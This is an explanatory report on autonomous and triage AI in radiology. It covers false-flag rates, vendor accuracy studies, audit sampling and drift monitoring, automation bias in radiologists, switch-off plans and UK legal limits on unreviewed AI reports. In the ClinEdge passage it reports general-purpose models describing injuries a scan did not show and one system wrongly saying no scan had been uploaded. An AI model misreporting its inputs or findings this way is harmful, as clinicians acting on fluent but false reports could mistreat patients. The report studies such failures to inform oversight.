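A flag for diverticulitis would usually be right, but a flag for free air would be right only about one time in 14. A free-air flag would still justify a phone call, because a perforated bowel can kill, but not an operation. Aidoc's separate tool for free abdominal gas was more accurate, with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 94.6%, according to Innolitics. In the same 1,000 scans, it would raise about 53 false flags instead of 113.

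Software also falsely flags more scans as it covers more conditions. If false flags for different conditions occurred independently, about 29% of the scans with none of a2z's seven conditions would get at least one false flag, as would about 24% of those with none of Aidoc's eleven. The true shares are probably lower, since one confusing scan may trigger several false flags. But a radiologist at home who gets a call for every flag will soon want a higher threshold for flagging, which would cause the software to miss more conditions.

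### Why no flag is not a normal report

When the software does not flag a scan, the patient is less likely to have a condition on its list. In the example, the chance of free air falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. The absence of a flag gives no information about conditions that are not on the list. The seven conditions that a2z-Unified-Triage covers do not include appendicitis, and Aidoc's January clearance includes appendicitis but not inflammation of the pancreas. The a2z clearance covers only unruptured aneurysms, so it provides no evidence on how the software handles ruptured ones.

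A scan may also have no flag because the software never analysed it properly. The a2z software is for adults aged 22 and over, and its makers tested it on image slices up to 5 mm thick. In that test, 3 of 678 scans failed quality control. Unless the hospital's system displays such failures, a doctor cannot tell whether the software checked an unflagged scan.

The number of cases AI misses also depends on its operating threshold. Aidoc's software has five threshold settings for each condition. For loss of blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall, sensitivity ranges from 97.3% to 89.7% across the settings, so the software would miss about 3 to 10 of every 100 patients with the condition. An emergency doctor on a night shift is unlikely to know which setting the hospital chose.

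ChestLink sends every doubtful chest X-ray to a radiologist, but triage software flags a scan only if its score is high enough, so a doubtful scan can look the same as a clear one. This is acceptable in ordinary use because the software never removes a scan from the queue or moves it down, and a radiologist reads it anyway. A doctor who sends a patient home at 3 a.m. because no flag appeared does so before a radiologist has read the scan.

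### What the First Read study tested

On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the study compared reports that radiologists wrote with and without First Read's drafts. Independent specialists, who didn't know which reports had used the drafts, rated every report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, an American system for scoring radiologists' reports.

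| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 3.3% | 4.8% |

That is 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans, a large improvement if it holds up. The blinded review is a strength because the reviewers could not favour either group. But Aidoc makes First Read and released the figures itself, and the two groups may not have had similar scans and radiologists. If the drafts went mainly to easier scans or better radiologists, that would explain some of the difference.

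These rates are not comparable with those of the Nottingham trainees, because Aidoc's reviewers probably had a broader idea of what was important. They judged about 80% of the discrepancies in CT reports written without drafts to be important, compared with 39% in Nottingham.

The study's main limitation as evidence about AI at night is that a radiologist checked every draft. Suppose the drafts had important errors in 60 of 1,000 CT scans, and the radiologists corrected 40 of these errors and added 4 of their own. The study would report 24 discrepancies, the same number as if the drafts had only 24 errors and the radiologists changed nothing. Emergency doctors acting on the unchecked drafts at night would face 60 errors in the first case and 24 in the second.

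The drafts may also influence the radiologist who is supposed to correct them. In its June announcement about First Read, Aidoc (2026) itself names automation bias as a known risk of AI in reporting.

An earlier study from a2z has the same limitation. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) had seven radiologists each read 50 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis to test AI drafts, and looked at the radiologists' agreement, confidence and mental effort.

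### How accurate is the AI without a radiologist?

The clearance tests measured AI alone, but only for one listed condition at a time. Mosaic has tested its draft-writing models more broadly, on 237,905 past examinations that radiologists had read without AI, including 71,707 CT scans. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of cases in which the AI, the original radiologist or both had reported a finding. The panels did not know which source had reported it.

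In Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, every model's drafts had a rate of clinically significant errors no higher than that of the original reports. This is the most direct evidence that AI drafts might be good enough to use alone. However, the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, and the AI could have a similar overall error rate but still miss more of the few conditions that kill patients overnight.

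According to the announcement, the AI also increased the detection of free air on CT by 40.6%. If this means 41 extra cases for every 100 that radiologists had reported, the radiologists left 29% of all the cases found by either them or the AI out of their reports. They seem unlikely to overlook such an urgent sign so often. Some of the extra cases may have been air expected after an operation, which a radiologist might not mention. The percentage also doesn't account for cases the AI missed.

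In a study at Northwell Health, a large American hospital group, an Aidoc algorithm analyzed 3,856 CT scans of the blood vessels in the head while radiologists read them as usual, without seeing its results. Specialists settled disagreements between the two. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the AI found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%.

These percentages imply there were 195 known aneurysms. The AI missed 30 that the radiologists had found, and the radiologists missed 55 that the AI had found. The AI also raised 46 false alarms, against about 11 for the radiologists. So the AI found more aneurysms, but a larger share of its reports were wrong. Because the specialists reviewed only disagreements, nobody knows how many aneurysms both missed.

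This is encouraging for periodic supervision in one respect: if the AI had read first, a radiologist in the morning could have caught the 30 aneurysms it missed. But many of the extra aneurysms the AI found were very small, and doctors usually assess or monitor those. The study therefore provides little evidence about brain bleeds that need emergency treatment at night.

Anyone counting errors in AI reports also has to consider how serious they are. For *RadMatch* (2026), which tests methods of scoring radiology reports, researchers planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, and four radiologists marked the errors they found. The radiologists judged only 29% of the 1,582 errors they marked to be significant. The share was 35% in chest reports and 24% in abdominal ones. Because the errors were planted, these figures do not show how often AI makes such errors.

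Most of the marked errors were invented findings, and the radiologists considered 71% of those insignificant. Invented findings may do more harm at night than the radiologists' ratings indicate. A radiologist who sees a false perforation in a draft deletes it, but an emergency doctor might wake a surgeon and move the patient to another hospital.

No study from 2026 appears to have measured, by severity, the errors in complete AI reports on a hospital's unselected emergency CT scans at night. Mosaic already has the material for such a study, since it has millions of drafts, each with the report that a radiologist eventually signed. If it published how often radiologists made changes that would have altered the patient's treatment, split by condition and time of day, hospitals would have a first estimate of how often unchecked drafts would contain errors that affect treatment. The estimate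 would be low because radiologists influenced by a draft leave some of its errors in place.

### General-purpose AI models

A doctor with no radiologist to call might instead give the images to a general-purpose AI model, but early results were poor. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, published in January 2026, tested seven models, which gave the right diagnosis in 17.3% of 2,520 attempts and in 20.7% of the attempts on CT scans. The best, Google's Gemini 2.0, was right in 29.2% of its attempts overall. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

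Newer open models still have trouble with CT. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026) asked models whether each of 18 findings was present on CT scans, without training them for the task first. On average, a finding was present 17% of the time, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right on about 83% of the questions. The model Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 88% of the questions and was right on 28%. Another model, Clef, was right on 78%.

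Clef ranked scans well for fluid around the lungs, scoring a scan with the finding higher than one without it about 96% of the time, though only nine scans had it. For lung nodules, the most common finding, Clef and Qwen3.8-27B both did worse than chance. Models in the same study were very good at recognising findings in written radiology reports, so a doctor impressed by how such a model handles a report could easily overestimate how well it reads scans.

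These were open models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial ones may do better. *ClinEdge* (October 2026) tested leading models on difficult cases from real patients, and doctors graded the answers. Some models described injuries that the X-ray, CT or MRI scan did not show. Others reported the obvious findings but left out the decisive ones, such as which parts of a broken pelvis were involved. One system responded that no CT scan had been uploaded, although one had. Because the cases were chosen for difficulty, the results do not provide an error rate for an ordinary night. They do show that a model can write fluently about a scan it has misread or not used at all, and an emergency doctor without training in CT may not notice.

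## How much checking is needed to catch the AI's mistakes?

An emergency doctor who cannot interpret a CT scan has little chance of noticing that the AI has misread it, so someone else has to check. Correcting every report the AI gets wrong requires a radiologist to read every scan soon enough for the correction to matter. Checking a sample may be enough to show whether the system makes too many errors or has become worse.

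### What a random sample can show

Suppose the AI issues 100 normal reports a night, and the next day a radiologist re-reads the scans for five of them, picked at random. If a fraction *p* of the normal reports are wrong, the chance that none of *n* re-read reports is wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, about 3/*n*. After 300 re-reads with no errors found, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 normal reports are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong, it needs about 3,000 re-reads with no errors found. At five a night, that takes 600 nights, during which the AI issues 60,000 normal reports.

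Suppose that 1 in 500 normal reports is wrong, slightly fewer than the 1 in 400 with a significant miss in the silent trial at five NHS sites. The AI then misses something in one patient every five nights. The audit finds its first miss after 100 nights on average, and by then about 20 patients have had a wrong report. Half the time the wait is under 70 nights, but one time in 20 it is more than 300, by which point the AI has missed something in about 60 patients.

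When radiologists re-read a 5% sample of scans, they catch one in 20 of the AI's misses, so an average of 20 patients have had a wrong report by the time the first miss is found. This average depends only on the share of scans re-read, not on the AI's accuracy or the hospital's size. A larger hospital finds its first miss sooner, but after just as many wrong reports. Re-reading 20% of the scans would cut the average to five patients but take four times the work.

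A single miss is also weak evidence that the AI has become worse. Suppose the AI is usually wrong about 1 in 1,000 of the scans it reports as normal, and a fault raises this to 4 in 1,000. If the hospital re-reads 500 of these scans over 100 nights, it can expect 0.5 misses without the fault and 2 with it. If it investigates whenever it finds three or more misses, it will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time but overlook the fault two times out of three.

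Ten hospitals that pool their audits of the same software would re-read 5,000 scans in those 100 nights and could expect 5 misses without the fault and 20 with it. An alarm limit of 12 would catch the fault 98% of the time. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to share audit findings across NHS networks, and catching such faults is a good reason to do so. However, pooling only helps with faults that affect every hospital, because a fault in one scanner would go unnoticed in the total.

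These calculations also assume that the re-reader notices everything the AI missed, which is optimistic. In a second group of patients that Gurabi and colleagues studied in Budapest, radiologists who could consult the AI missed 57 of 567 confirmed fractures, while the AI alone missed 37. The radiologists or the AI had found each confirmed fracture, so the number that both missed is unknown. If re-readers catch only half of the AI's misses, the hospital needs 6,000 clean re-reads instead of 3,000, and collecting them takes 1,200 nights.

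Once an audit finds a miss, the hospital can look back for other patients whose scans the AI misread. After 100 nights, 9,500 normal reports remain unchecked, and re-reading those scans at three minutes each would take 475 hours. A hospital would more realistically start with the scans most like the one the AI got wrong, such as those from the same scanner.

### Finding errors sooner

A hospital can choose which scans to re-read instead of picking them at random. The obvious candidates are scans the AI cleared with a score close to the operating threshold or with high estimated uncertainty. Hospitals can also use later results, such as a CT scan or biopsy. Brady and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's answers with another model's and checking whether each new image resembles the AI's training images.

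The table compares these methods for the same hospital, with 100 normal reports a night and two errors per 1,000. It relies on three invented assumptions. Half of the misses are among the ten cleared scans closest to the threshold, and the radiologist re-reads five of those ten. A quarter of the misses are discovered within 30 days through later care. The second AI model flags five normal reports a night and catches half of the misses.

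| Method | Re-reads per night | Average wait for the first known miss | Patients missed by then | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5 | 100 nights | 20 | No particular kind of error, but most errors of every kind |
| Scans close to the threshold | 5 | 20 nights | 4 | Misses the AI made with confidence |
| Later diagnoses | 0 | Up to 50 nights | Up to 10 | Patients who recover, go elsewhere or fall ill much later |
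| Second AI model | 5 | 10 nights | 2 | Misses that both models make |

The second model looks best here because it examines all 100 scans and leads the radiologist to half of the errors by morning, so the radiologist can also correct some individual reports. But its advantage depends on how much the two models differ. If they learned from similar images and overlook the same faint tumours, the second might catch only one in ten of the first one's misses. The average wait would then be 50 nights, and 10 patients would have had a wrong report.

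Targeted samples also overstate the AI's overall error rate, because the radiologist chooses scans where errors are likely. A hospital that re-reads four scans close to the threshold and one at random each night would still find its first miss after about 24 nights, and the random scans would gradually provide an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

Brady and colleagues also describe running a fixed set of difficult test scans through the software at intervals. This can show immediately that a software update has changed the AI's answers, but because the test scans are always the same, it won't detect that the AI reads images from a new scanner badly.

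### How ATMON monitors a screening site

The certificate for Vara's mammography software depends on a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON tracks a series of signals and does not re-read mammograms. Vara has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019, but its public descriptions of ATMON do not include the limits that trigger a reversion or any record of how often reversions have happened.

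ATMON sets the operating threshold for each site and then monitors it, according to *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a notice from VI Partners, an investor in Vara. Sites need their own thresholds because the same software can score images from different machines differently. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a threshold for each device cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third.

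A threshold can also go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AI still distinguished cancers from normal mammograms as well as before, but its thresholds no longer suited the images. After about two weeks the researchers changed the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

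ATMON tracks changes to the mammography machines because even a routine update can disrupt the AI's performance. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a site where the AI's recall rate tripled to nearly half of all examinations after a software upgrade to the mammography system. A new threshold solved the problem.

Staff quickly notice an upgrade that raises the AI's scores, because it creates a lot of work. If an upgrade lowered the scores instead, the AI would clear more mammograms, including some with cancer, and radiologists might not notice because they would have less work. Monitoring therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit on the share of mammograms the AI clears.

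ATMON also tracks system health and daily performance signals, which Vara does not list. Vara's older page *The Difference is in the Data* describes checking that the AI's scores stay within expected ranges and comparing the scores of confirmed cancers with those of other examinations. Suppose a site screens 100 women a day and the AI normally clears half of them. The number cleared each day would vary by about five in either direction by chance, so a jump from 50 to 65 would stand out within a day or two. But if the AI began to miss 6% of cancers instead of 2%, that number would hardly change, because a site of this size screens a woman with cancer only about every other day.

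Cancer detection and recall rates are closer to what matters for patients, but changes in them take longer to recognise. Suppose detection at the site fell from 6.7 to 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, the difference between the two groups in the German PRAIM study. With 2,000 women a month, the site would find about 11 cancers a month instead of 13, but the monthly number varies by about four through chance alone. The site would need results from about 39,000 women to have an 80% chance of recognising the fall. That would take nearly 20 months, during which it would miss about 39 more cancers.

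The recall rate is even less useful for detecting missed cancers. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) gives PRAIM's recall rates as 37.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.3 without. The two groups' cancer detection rates differed by nearly 18%, but their recall rates differed by only about 2%. A site that monitored only its recall rate could therefore stop finding a sixth of its cancers without noticing.

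According to TechRepublic, ATMON can automatically stop the AI from reporting at a site if the signals there leave their limits. Vara compares this to a pilot taking over from an autopilot. The limits are hard to set. If a site has five daily signals and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, ATMON will stop the AI unnecessarily at least once in 78% of months. Wider limits would reduce the false alarms but let real faults continue for longer.

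Screening programs can tolerate a cautious system better than a hospital at night can. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, half of the mammograms already waited more than two days for their first human reading. After a reversion, women at a screening site might wait a few more days for a letter, but in an emergency department someone has to read the next scan immediately.

### Which signals arrive in time?

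Monitoring detects a broken system fastest and missed cancers slowest. The table gives detection times for a screening site like the one above.

| Signal | When it becomes useful | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the software fails to process | The same day | Wrong readings of images it does process |
| Scores and share of mammograms cleared | Within days, for a large shift | Errors the AI has made since it started |
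| Recall rate | About two weeks, for a large shift | A loss of cancers that barely changes recalls |
| Cancer detection rate | More than a year, for a loss of one cancer per 1,000 women | Smaller losses |
| Cancers found between screenings or at the next one | Months to three years | Cancers in women who leave the programme |

The last of these signals can take about three years to arrive, as Kelly and colleagues' earlier data from 115,973 British women show. Of the 2,001 cancers found within 39 months of a mammogram, screening caught 876 at the time. Another 336 appeared before the next screening, three years later in the UK, and 789 were found at that screening. So 56% of the cancers surfaced later. Many of these were probably invisible or absent on the original mammogram, but the AI flagged about a quarter of them, so at least some had left a trace. Measured against all cancers found within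 the 39 months, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the AI 54.1%.

Even the faster signals vary a lot. The London services saw 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and the weekly numbers varied so much that Kelly and colleagues consider drift hard to detect in this kind of screening.

By the time late results arrive, the hospital may be using a different version of the software. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that ran the old and new versions of a lung nodule measurement tool on the same scans after an update. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change follow-up. After such an update, 3,000 re-reads that found no mistakes by the old version are little evidence about the new one, so the hospital has to start counting again.

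Missed injuries and emergencies are diagnosed much sooner than conditions missed in screening. A patient with a missed hip fracture will probably be back within days. Follow-up is therefore more useful for a fracture service than for a screening programme, provided that the hospital links the second visit to the AI's original result.

### Does the radiologist really check?

Delayed full review is meant to correct individual reports, but it works only if the radiologist finds what the AI missed. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS breast screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. Their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using AI.

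If those figures applied to a morning review, radiologists who could see the AI's answers would find about four in ten of the cancers it had missed, instead of seven in ten. The experiment cannot establish this precisely, because it involved few readers and all of them read without AI first. Also, nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, which readers seldom see in ordinary screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it as a pilot study whose results the researchers want interpreted with care.

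Experience only partly protects radiologists from following an AI's mistakes. In the mammography experiment where wrong suggestions reduced trainees' accuracy to about 20%, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The suggestions came from a simulated AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so these figures do not apply directly to a real product.

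Showing radiologists which areas of a scan influenced the AI may help somewhat. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations on 200 mammograms by one category. Heatmaps of the influential areas reduced the share of these cases in which junior readers followed the wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most senior readers were still misled in about one case in six. The study had only two readers at each level of experience, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

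However, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion when that opinion came from AI rather than a human. This suggests that some distrust of the software can be useful. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%).

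In a 2026 study from Munich, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the chest X-rays of 1,200 patients without AI and then with each of four commercial AI tools. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three of the radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the tools consistently made them more accurate, and some radiologists raised more false alarms for lung nodules and fluid around the lungs with certain tools. A radiologist who checks the AI's overnight readings with its results on the screen may likewise work faster and feel more confident without catching more of its errors.

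Other studies find that AI makes readers better. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions one, published a week after the eye-tracking study, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in the number of cancers they found. Both findings can be true. AI can help readers overall because it is usually right, and still make them worse on the scans it gets wrong, which are the ones a hospital needs the morning check for.

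### What it means when nobody overrules the AI

BoneXpert estimates the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand, and its makers designed it to replace the radiologist for this task. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) surveyed European radiologists who used it. Of the 97 who replied, 40% said they never overruled its estimate, and another 43% said they did so in fewer than 5% of cases. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes BoneXpert.

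This may be automation bias, but it may also be good judgement. BoneXpert agrees closely with the average of several human experts and rejects images it cannot interpret, and small errors in its task seldom do much harm. In the survey, 60% of the radiologists said they still examined the X-ray for signs of disease, which BoneXpert does not assess. Only 18% had stopped looking at the image altogether.

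A hospital can better judge whether its checks work by estimating how many corrections to expect. If 3 in 1,000 of the AI's readings are wrong and radiologists review 10,000 a year, they should overrule about 30. If they overrule none, either the AI is far better than expected or the radiologists are not finding its errors. To find out which, the hospital could have another radiologist read a few hundred of the scans without seeing the AI's answers.

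If an audit samples only scans that the AI cleared, the radiologist re-reading them knows the AI's answer without seeing it. To hide the answer, the hospital could mix in scans that the AI flagged and some old scans whose correct diagnosis it already knows. The old scans would also show how often the radiologists miss something, which the hospital needs to know to interpret an audit that finds no mistakes.

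### Reviewing a night's scans in one batch

Suppose a radiologist arrives at seven and finds 100 scans that the AI cleared overnight. At three minutes each, they take five hours to read, so an error in the last one would go uncorrected until noon. It makes more sense to start with patients who went home without seeing a doctor and those for whom a miss would be most dangerous than to read the scans in order of arrival. Vestfold's rule of reading doubtful results first is a version of this.

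Errors may be harder to spot because they are so rare in the batch. At two misses per 1,000 normal reports, a radiologist who reads 100 a morning will find at most one error a week. People tend to miss rare things more often, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and a batch from which the AI has removed almost everything abnormal is close to the worst case for it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes an editorial in which Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, raises the effect's importance for AI-supported mammography.

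Readers may also spend the least time on scans the AI has left unmarked. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. More marks take longer to examine, but readers may therefore spend the least time on scans where the AI has missed a cancer entirely.

Batch review also adds work to a single shift. Brain and spine specialists made more errors per scan on busy shifts than on quiet ones, so 100 extra scans before lunch may affect the day's other patients too. Dividing the batch among several radiologists and mixing it with their ordinary work would ease both problems, but some corrections would come later. No study seems to have compared the two approaches for AI-cleared scans, although a hospital with delayed full review could do so quite easily.

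### When radiologists see fewer normal scans

Nash and colleagues expect autonomous reporting to leave radiologists with more subtle and complicated X-rays, which could tire them and lead to errors. They also worry that radiologists who seldom see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in calling one normal. Trainees also need to see normal scans, because recognising one can be harder than recognising disease.

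How much the AI changes the share of abnormal scans that radiologists see depends on where it is used. In the Danish study of ChestLink, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal before the AI cleared any, and 78% of those left for the radiologists were, so their job hardly changed. Wolfe makes the same point about screening. If 0.4% of women have cancer and the AI removes half of the mammograms, the share rises only to about 0.8%. The change is much bigger at a clinic where 5% of X-rays are abnormal and the AI clears 80%, because about a quarter of the remaining X-rays are then abnormal.

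This need not make radiologists less accurate. If they miss more disease when it is rare, they may miss less when it becomes more common, though they may also raise more false alarms. Studies of past scans usually cannot measure such changes. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, for example, assumes in its simulation that radiologists read the remaining mammograms exactly as before.

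Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks and giving radiologists a random selection of normal X-rays. The audit sample could serve as that selection, so re-reading it would both check the AI and keep radiologists in practice. Nash and colleagues also suggest that trainees give a second report on X-rays the AI has cleared. This would be good teaching, but a trainee may miss the faint findings that are most important for an audit to catch, so a senior radiologist should still read the audit sample.

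Radiologists' loss of skill matters most when the AI fails. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists may no longer be good enough at a task to take it back from the software. If autonomous reporting ended after three years, thousands of scans would go back to radiologists who had read few like them in that time.

### Switching the AI off at 3 a.m.

Brady and colleagues want a simple way to disable autonomous AI, staff who can recognise how it fails, and a written plan for how the department works while someone investigates a failure. The Royal College of Radiologists wants each department to name a person responsible for monitoring. That person will usually be asleep if a radiographer notices at three in the morning that the AI has classified two obvious fractures as normal.

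The plan should therefore let the people on duty stop the AI. A sensible rule would let any radiographer or emergency doctor do so without asking permission, but let only the named person restart it. The system could also stop automatically when the trigger needs no judgement, such as an untested update, a run of images that the software failed to process, or a share of normal results outside the set limits.

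If audit results are used to trigger action, each audit needs enough scans to distinguish a real change from chance. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of disagreement between AI and radiologists over collapsed lungs rising from 3% to 8% across two audits. It suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring more closely until the cause is clear. Chance could easily produce that rise if each audit covered 100 cases, but almost certainly not if each covered 500. A hospital with small audits might still pause the AI as a precaution, but it should expect to find nothing wrong fairly often.

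Staff do not always have to stop the AI everywhere. In the monitoring example from Venugopal and colleagues, staff paused it for one scanner. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an illustrative case of a child with a brain bleed whose CT scan waited for hours because the triage software was not authorised for children. The radiographer had seen the bleed but assumed the AI would flag it. The department kept the AI for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the radiologist's queue.

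Someone then has to read the scans the AI no longer handles. If it normally clears 100 a night, that is about five hours of extra work for a radiologist. An on-call radiologist at home may manage the scans from one scanner but not the whole hospital's. A remote reading company could read them if the hospital has already given it access to its images and agreed how quickly it must start. Otherwise the emergency doctor has to read the X-rays alone, keep patients with worrying symptoms until morning, and transfer those who need a CT read urgently.

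Before it starts using the AI, the hospital should decide who will read the scans if the AI is switched off, and try the plan out on an ordinary night. If nobody can take over, staff will hesitate to switch the AI off even when they have good reason to. The morning team also has to re-read the scans the AI cleared between the last time the hospital knew it was working properly and the time it was switched off.

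## Where is reading without prompt human review legal?

A hospital may have a good plan for checking the AI but no legal right to let it act before a radiologist reviews its work. Device law determines whether a company may sell software for that use, while laws on radiation, medical practice and payment determine whether a hospital may use it that way. In Europe, Oxipit and Vara have certificates that cover reports no radiologist reads, so most of the remaining obstacles there are outside device law.

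The table shows whether a hospital may treat a patient or send them home based on the AI's reading before a radiologist reads the scan, or if no radiologist ever reads it.

| Place | Before a radiologist reads the scan | Without a radiologist ever reading it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, if another trained person evaluates the scan and makes the decision | Only if another trained person evaluates it |
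| European Union | Depends on national law | Device law allows it for certified products, but national rules may not |
| United States, mammograms | No, a qualified physician has to interpret the mammogram | No |
| United States, other scans | Yes, if a licensed doctor makes the decision | In practice, only if another licensed practitioner interprets the scan |

These laws mostly require a qualified person to interpret the scan, and that person does not always have to be a radiologist. In the UK, for example, specially trained radiographers report many X-rays.

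### The British rule that a human must evaluate every scan

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, apply to X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. They do not cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. Each exposure needs a referrer to request it, a practitioner to decide that it is justified, and an operator to carry out the practical tasks. The employer, usually the hospital trust, must also make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of the result.

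In the UK, the ban on autonomous AI reports is implied by the definitions in IR(ME)R rather than stated explicitly. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* define clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". This is a task for an operator, who must be a trained person authorised by the employer to do it. Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because a human operator must be the final signatory.

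The Care Quality Commission, which enforces IR(ME)R in England, interprets the regulations the same way. According to its guidance, *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only qualified and trained humans can be responsible for clinical evaluation, and AI may support human decisions but not replace them. The regulator last reviewed this guidance in January 2023, but the NHS still had it online in July 2026.

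Even if ministers allowed software to act as an operator, the word "implications" might mean that the software needs the patient's history as well as the image to produce a valid evaluation.

The definition does not set a deadline, however, so a radiologist who reads an X-ray the next morning still provides a human evaluation. During the night, an emergency doctor with suitable training can look at the image, consider the AI's result and treat the patient. British emergency doctors already act on their own reading of X-rays before the formal report, so adding AI changes the legal position very little.

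Delayed full review can therefore be legal in the UK if a trained person makes the decision at night. It would be much harder to defend a service in which a radiographer simply passed on the AI's answer and the patient went home. Auditing only a sample of autonomous reports is not legal, because no human would evaluate the remaining scans. Having a radiologist sign the AI's reports in bulk without opening the images would not make this legal, since the regulations require an interpretation.

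### Can patients refuse an automated reading?

Nash and colleagues describe Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation as a right to opt out of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as a clinical diagnosis. A hospital with autonomous reporting would therefore need a radiologist to read the scans of patients who opted out. Nash and colleagues also want hospitals to label AI-generated reports so that patients know they have received one.

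The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. They loosen the general rule but keep strict conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. For these decisions, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that supports the decision. A hospital might therefore have to ask each patient to opt in, rather than just let them opt out, unless Parliament authorised the practice.

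Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in it. A general practitioner probably has a meaningful part if they receive a normal report, consider the patient's symptoms and decide against a CT scan. No human takes part if the patient just gets an automatic message that the X-ray is normal, with no further appointment.

IR(ME)R is a bigger obstacle than the data protection rules, because patients can satisfy those rules by consenting but cannot waive the hospital's duty under IR(ME)R to have a person evaluate the scan.

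### British policy since April 2026

Regulators have moved to make medical AI easier to introduce, but not to remove the human reader. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had set up a year earlier, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they have been shown to be safe in use. It also wants AI devices to be monitored continuously throughout their working life.

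HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that early deployments could go to healthcare providers that can show they are ready, with extra risk controls. This would suit autonomous reporting well, because a few hospitals could collect evidence about misses under strict conditions before others adopted the software.

The government agreed on 6 October to take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, in which companies test AI devices under the regulator's supervision. The government's response does not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The MHRA authorises products for sale, but ministers would still have to amend IR(ME)R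 before a hospital could let one report alone. Nash and colleagues want regulators, professionals, companies and patients to agree on the safety thresholds that would justify this.

The government is meanwhile funding AI that helps radiologists. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes a £20 million plan to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029 as a "second pair of eyes". About half of the trusts already have it. If the law changed, many hospitals would have suitable computer connections and some experience with AI, but they would still need a product authorised for autonomous use.

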